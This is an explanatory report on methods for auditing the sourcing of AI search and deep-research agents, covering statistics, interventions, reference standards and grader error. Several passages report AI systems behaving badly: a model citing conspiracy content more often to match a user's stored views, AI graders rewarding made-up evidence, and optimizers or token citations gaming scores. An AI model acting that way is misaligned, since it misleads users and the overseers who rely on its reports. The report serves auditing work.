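In August 2025, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Between 55% and 95% of the deep research answers to debate questions were one-sided. The test for one-sidedness is crude, because an answer passes if it contains one statement on each side and fails if it gives only the well-supported side of a settled question. The debate questions were leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, so the test is probably best at detecting answers that accept the user's premise.

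DeepTRACE doesn't cover the agent's queries or the pages it opened, and it includes no experiments on cause. Other methods do some of this. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes software called TRACE that runs a commercial model with a search tool whose results the researcher fixes in advance. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can find the step at which another agent's search went wrong, based on 1,243 failed searches. (A scoring method for whole searches, *TRACE* (2026), has the same name as Hagar's software but is unrelated.)

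| Method | Searches and pages read | Answer and citations | Tests of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Not covered | Support, one-sidedness, confidence | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Logged, over a fixed pool of studies | Not graded | Order of results, choice of studies, stopping |
| Selvam and Ghosh | Logged, then frozen | Pages cited | A page's position and layout |
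| Hagar | Logged, with fixed results | Pages cited | Stored notes about the user |
| Song and colleagues | Results logged, pages not opened | Items chosen | Source labels |
| *SearchAuditor* | Logged, with the model's reasoning | Whether the answer is right | None, but annotators mark the failing step |

The full procedure below therefore combines published methods and adds some steps to fill the gaps.

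### Questions, wording and repeats

The auditor should choose questions from all four kinds of dispute and report the results for each kind separately, because an average could hide the fact that a model always hedges.

Each question needs several neutral wordings and some that imply an opinion. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) is a good model. It used 157 yes-or-no questions about baby care and pregnancy in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. It included a question only if all three versions sounded like something people would search for. Topic names can also be loaded, so Minici and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia article titles.

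A model can also pick up a user's opinions from its memory. Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 midterm elections, giving them the same ten search results for each question. A one-sentence note that the user liked to read a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. With a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while OpenAI's models never cited one. A control note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, which suggests that the other notes mattered because of their content. Auditors should therefore switch memory off or vary it deliberately.

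The auditor then has to run every wording of the question several times. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a suggestion to start with seven or eight repeats. It adds that this number comes from a small set of Swiss queries and that researchers should continue until the uncertainty is small enough for their purpose. Repeats are still needed when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. In one audit that the survey cites, 9 to 28% of decisions still changed between runs at that setting.

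Schulte and colleagues found that cited sources overlapped about as little between runs on the same day as between consecutive days, so changes on the web probably didn't cause most of the variation. Spreading the runs over several days and mixing the test conditions in random order is still sensible, because an unannounced update to the model could otherwise affect one condition more than another. The questions should also include less popular subjects. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, reports that results from smaller communities were considerably less reproducible.

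### What to record and what to compare it with

For each run, the auditor should save the exact question, the model version the provider reports, every query, every result in order, the text the model received from each page, any failed downloads, and the answer with its citations. Coders then record who owns each page, where its main claim originated, what kind of person it quotes, and which side it supports. They shouldn't know which pages the model cited, because that could influence their coding.

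Three baselines are useful for describing the model's choices: ordinary search results for the same question on the same day, the pages the model retrieved, and a pool of documents chosen before the test. Xiao and colleagues let a public research agent search pools of this third kind for 36 debate tasks. They classed the evidence as positive, negative or neutral. After two selections, the average of the documents the agent had read fell into a different class from the whole pool's average 49% of the time.

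Xiao and colleagues' statistical correction estimates the pool's average from the documents an agent read, and it reduced the error rate to 31%. It gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose, so it needs a log of how likely the agent was to choose each one. The researchers also prove that a correction that works can't measure how much a search method skewed the reading, because the corrected estimates should still agree even if two agents read very different parts of the same pool. To measure the skew, an auditor has to change the search method and compare what the agents read.

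### When the provider hides the earlier steps

Many products show only the answer and its links. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that these links aren't a complete record of what the system retrieved. An auditor can still check how concentrated the sources are, how much they overlap between runs, whether the cited pages support the claims, whether the answer discloses who owns those pages, and how much the wording of the question matters. But if a good local article is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the model left it out or never received it.

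An auditor can run some causal tests without the logs. OpenAI lets developers exclude websites from a search, so the auditor can block the most-cited site and see whether the answer changes. For most other tests, the auditor can run the same model in open software with a logged search tool. Hagar says that TRACE doesn't attempt to reproduce any commercial product, which has its own instructions and tools. An effect found in TRACE is therefore good evidence that the model can behave that way, but weak evidence of how often it does so in ChatGPT. The best compromise is to measure how often a pattern occurs in the product and investigate its causes in the open software.

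### Four interventions

An auditor can run an experiment on an agent's sources in two ways. The first is to freeze everything the agent retrieved, change one thing and have the model write the answer again. Selvam and Ghosh did this with software that compared each altered transcript with the original and stopped if anything else had changed. The second is to control the search tool and let the agent search afresh. Freezing isolates the final choice of sources but misses effects on later searches, and these effects can be large. Xiao and colleagues gave their public agent the same documents in two different orders, and by the fourth round its queries differed in 64% of the paired runs.

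The first intervention is to **swap the source labels** on two passages, both the name and the web address, without changing the text. When Song and colleagues hid both and then restored them in stages, restoring the address accounted for more than 80% of the total effect in nine of 11 models. An auditor who changed only the newspaper's name could miss most of a source preference.

The second test is to **remove the most-cited source**. As a control, the auditor also removes an equally long page that the model retrieved but didn't cite. It helps to run the test both with frozen pages and with a fresh search. If the answer changes only when the pages are frozen, the agent needed the information but could find it elsewhere.

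The third is to **replace copies with independent reports**. The auditor prepares three sets of pages:

- one report
- the same report and four copies of it
- five reports of independent origin that agree with each other

Each set also includes the same opposing report. The first two sets should produce roughly the same answer, and the third should move the answer further towards the majority. If the second and third sets have the same effect, the model is counting pages. Length and layout should match across the sets, because Selvam and Ghosh found that a page with headings and lists received half a citation more per answer than a prose version with the same facts.

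The fourth step is to **vary the share of documents on each side**, for example from nine against one to one against nine. An answer about the cause of global warming should barely change, while an answer about this morning's plane crash should change if the extra pages contain independent eyewitness accounts. A model whose answers change a lot on both questions is probably counting pages, and one whose answers change on neither may be ignoring them.

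### A label-swap test in numbers

Suppose an auditor chooses 12 questions and runs five tests on each. In each test, the model answers from two opposing passages, then answers again after the auditor swaps the source labels. As a control, it also answers again with nothing changed. The order of the passages stays the same within each test. An answer counts as changed if it switches sides. The figures are invented:

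| Number of questions | Changes in five swaps (each) | Changes in five plain reruns (each) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 80 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In total, the answer changed in 18 of 60 swaps (30%) and 6 of 60 plain reruns (10%). The difference of 20 percentage points is the estimated effect of the labels. Without the reruns, the auditor would have attributed all 30 points to the labels. The auditor should also check the direction of the changes. If the model gives one outlet more weight, most of the changed answers should switch to the passage that now carries that outlet's name.

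The simplest uncertainty range treats the 60 tests as independent. The standard error is then

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 60 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 60) = 0.07

and the 95% range runs from about 6 to 34 points. But five tests share each question, so they aren't independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error three times as large. *evalci* (2026) makes the same point about repeated answers to one question.

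The remedy is to calculate one difference for each question and use the spread of those 12 numbers:

standard error = s / √m = 33 / √12 = 9.5 points

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of questions. With only 12 questions, the 95% range is about 2.2 standard errors either way, or −1 to 41 points. It now includes zero. The labels seem to matter a lot on three questions, but the auditor can't yet say that they matter on disputed questions in general.

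A randomization test, related to one Hagar used, gives a similar result. If the labels had no effect, each question's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Four questions have a nonzero difference, and all four differences are positive. Four signs would all agree by chance in 2 of 16 combinations, or 12.5% of the time.

Adding questions would narrow the range far more than repeating runs. In a theoretical example of Miller's, a second run per question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs cut it by at most two thirds. If the auditor had tested 60 questions once each and found the same totals, the range would have been close to the first one, 6 to 34.

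Rankings of outlets need ranges too. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found that one site had 9.5% of citations and another 6% in 200 queries about running gear. The ranges were 5.5 to 12.5% and 4 to 8%, so the order could easily have been due to chance. (Sielinski works for a company in the AI visibility business, but anyone can check this calculation.)

The auditor should also test the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference, and including a change known to have an effect. If the audit finds a label effect between two sets of plain reruns, something in the audit is wrong.

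### A test for indexing

Suppose that officials who have taken a position on a proposed tariff are 80 to 20 in favour, the relevant experts are split 50 to 50, and the sources that a model cites are 75 to 25 in favour. (These figures are invented as well.) The cited sources are 5 points from the officials and 25 from the experts. On a scale where 0 matches the experts and 1 matches the officials, the model is at

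(75 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.83

If the model cited 40 independent sources, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% figure is roughly 62% to 88%. That rules out an even split but not an exact match with the officials.

This pattern suggests indexing, but other causes could produce it. Supporters of the tariff may publish more pages, or the model may prefer their politics. In either case, the cited sources would probably still favour the tariff's side on a similar issue where officials were divided. Under indexing, they wouldn't. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test on such issues:

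| | Officials | Experts | Sources if indexing | Sources if the lean is fixed | Sources if the model follows experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials mostly agree | 80–20 | 50–50 | Near 80–20 | 75–25 | Near 50–50 |
| Officials and experts divided | 50–50 | 50–50 | Near 50–50 | 75–25 | Near 50–50 |
| Only officials divided | 50–50 | 80–20 | Near 50–50 | 75–25 | Near 80–20 |

The second row distinguishes indexing from a fixed lean, and the third distinguishes it from following the experts. The audit needs more than one issue of each kind because issues differ in many other ways. The auditor should measure the split among officials from votes and speeches, as in Zaller and Chiu's test of the press, not from the news pages the model found.

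The most convincing case would be a single issue on which officials change their minds while the experts don't, as happened with contra aid. The auditor would need saved answers from before the change, so it would help to start collecting them while officials are still arguing. The auditor could also run a laboratory version by inventing a policy, writing news pages in which officials are split 80 to 20 or 50 to 50, and keeping the expert pages the same. This would show whether the model itself follows officials, whereas in live search it may just be passing on the news that was indexed.

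### A reference for due weight

The auditor needs a source for the 50 to 50 split among experts and should choose it before seeing any of the model's answers.

An expert survey is the most direct reference if it covered the same question, as the panel of economists did with the minimum wage. The auditor should check who was invited, how many replied and when, and keep the undecided as a separate group, because leaving them out would make the experts look more polarized than they are.

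A systematic review collects all the studies that meet stated criteria, so it describes the evidence instead of opinions about it. Xiao and colleagues scored the studies in such reviews by direction and weighted them equally, which they call a convention. Their method also allows weights for quality or duplicate sources. Equal weighting gives a tiny study as much influence as a huge one, and a review can't include results that nobody published. Xiao and colleagues describe the average score as a target for that pool of documents, not as the truth about the question.

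If neither exists, the auditor can convene a panel that includes people on opposing sides of the question. Each member writes down which views a fair answer must cover, roughly how much space each deserves, and why. The members then read each other's reasons and revise their estimates. Agreement between people who want different answers is more convincing than agreement within one camp. If they still disagree, the auditor can accept any answer within the range of their estimates, such as 40 to 60% of the space for one view. A panel on vaccines and autism with equal seats for both camps would build false balance into the standard. Auditors should therefore choose members for their knowledge of the evidence, and shouldn't use such a panel to reopen a question that reviews have settled.

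When there is no usable reference, the auditor shouldn't score proportions. The auditor can still report the answer's split next to that of ordinary search results, without claiming that either is right, and can score the criteria that don't depend on weights, such as tracing claims to their origin and identifying interested parties. For breaking news, the fairest comparison is with what reporters had established by the time the agent answered. For questions about values, the auditor can use polls and parliamentary debates to list the arguments to look for.

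### Errors by AI graders

Checking everything by hand is slow. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports that 20 research runs contained about 8,800 items to check, and that checking them all once took 25 to 50 hours of work. Most audits therefore use AI graders, which also make mistakes.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used a grader to make about 80,000 judgements of whether a source supported a statement. In a sample of 100, the grader's judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgements. The gap between 12.5% and 97.5% unsupported statements is probably too large for grading errors to explain, but a gap of a few points between two products would mean little.

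Graders can also reward the appearance of evidence. In one case in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a grader favoured a report with no references because it contained specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction". The grader had acknowledged that the report's citations might be fictional.

Using several graders helps because results can depend on which grader is used. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between three graders accounted for 44% of the variance in a safety benchmark's results, while the wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than half a percent. In this and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. But graders can all make the same mistake, so people should check a random sample from every model and test condition. They also need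 to check the answer key. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their grader disagreed with the reference labels, 28 of the labels were wrong or outdated.

As in Song and colleagues' study, the grader shouldn't see the sources' names, since it may share the preferences the audit measures.

If people have checked enough answers, the auditor can correct for the grader's known error rates:

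true rate = (observed rate − false alarms) / (detection rate − false alarms)

Suppose the grader in the label-swap example catches 90% of real changes and wrongly reports a change in 10% of unchanged answers. The corrected rate for swaps is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 25%. The corrected rate for plain reruns is zero, so all six apparent changes could be grading errors. The estimated effect of the labels rises from 20 percentage points to 25, but its uncertainty range also widens.

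### Gaming the score

Once an auditor publishes a score, companies have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. If an answer cites one newspaper eight times and two other sites once each, its HHI is 6,600. If the company then trains the model to add ten token citations, each to a different new site, the HHI drops to 1,900 even though the argument hasn't changed. DeepTRACE's test for one-sidedness is even easier to pass, since one opposing sentence is enough.

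This has already happened with AI graders in another field. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that found which keywords a grader rewarded and began every explanation with them. The scores went up even though the added text meant nothing. The grader also matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 52% of the time on the full set of 54.

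The removal test is the best defence against token citations. If removing ten of the cited pages leaves the answer unchanged, those pages shouldn't count towards the diversity of its sources. Pages that support the same claim need to be removed together, since each could look unnecessary while the others remain. Testing every answer would be expensive, but a random sample is enough if the company can't predict which answers will be tested.

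Auditors should publish their methods but keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly. This is especially important for search agents, because an agent could find a published answer key on the web.

Companies can also test several versions and publish the best result. In Messing's analysis of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, a better grading design reduced the room for this kind of gaming by about 43%. *Ask Again* (2026) points out that a change in the answers to one prompt can be ordinary variation between runs, so a company that claims an update improved its model's sourcing should measure many prompts before and after the update.
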